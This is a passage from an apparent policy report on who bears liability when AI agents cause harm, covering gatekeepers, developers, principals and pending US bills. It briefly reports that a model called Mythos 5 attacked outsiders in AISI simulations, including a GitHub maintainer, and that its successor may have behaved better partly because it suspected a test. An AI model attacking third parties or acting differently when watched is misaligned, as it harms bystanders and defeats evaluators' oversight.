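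But few supporters of access want gatekeepers to admit everything. Boulos favours the ACCESS Act, a US bill that would make large platforms build interfaces that let outside agents inspect and perhaps remove a user's data. He says its drafters took care to leave platforms free to protect their users. The DMA similarly lets platforms take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, if they can justify them. The main disagreement is over who decides whether a measure meets that standard.

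One useful test of fairness is whether the gatekeeper's own agent has to pass the same check as its rivals. The gatekeeper could also publish separate refusal rates for its own agents and for others. Equal rules can still be unfair. For example, if an app store required every agent to run on the store's servers, its own agent would comply automatically and most rivals would have to leave.

### Who should pay for the harm

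Liability could fall on the gatekeeper, the principal or the AI model's developer. Current law spreads it unevenly. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users publish, while banks can face large fines for weak checks on their customers.

When an agent misreads a request, its principal is the natural choice to act as a check, because the principal can limit what the agent may do and review its first few purchases. That doesn't help when nobody can find the principal.

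The developer is a better choice when neither the principal nor anyone else could easily have prevented the harm, because it can change the model's behaviour for all its customers at once. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5. Even if part of the drop is due to the model's suspicion that it was being tested, developers clearly have some influence over how often their models attack outsiders.

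Several proposals in the US Congress would put more responsibility on developers, though none of them is law:

- The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a minimum that states could exceed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that affect third parties.
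- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue a developer when its agents cause harm, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Unlike the SAFE AI Act, it would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

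Under a rule like the SAFE AI Act's, the GitHub maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted might have had a claim against Anthropic if the attack had cost him money, even though nobody at Anthropic or AISI had intended it. But AISI had switched off some of the model's safeguards, so Anthropic could reasonably have asked AISI to share the cost.

Whether a developer has to pay for harm done with its agent depends largely on whose intention counts. If a fraudster tells an agent to build phishing sites, the fraudster intends the harm but the developer doesn't. If the developer had to pay in such cases, it would have a strong reason to watch its customers closely and refuse anything doubtful, which would make it another gatekeeper. The developer would also have little control over a model that people download and run on their own computers.

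*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and whether somebody should be responsible for harm that an agent causes during testing, before it goes on sale.

Gatekeepers are easy to find and usually have money, so victims would often prefer to sue them. But if a registrar had to pay for every phishing site it failed to predict, it would probably refuse customers like Sam. A narrower rule could make it pay only for losses that occur after it has received good evidence and had, say, two days to act. Few of the blocklisted .loan domains that Interisle examined went offline in their first year. A registrar that had to pay for losses while such domains stayed online would have a much stronger reason to read its abuse reports.
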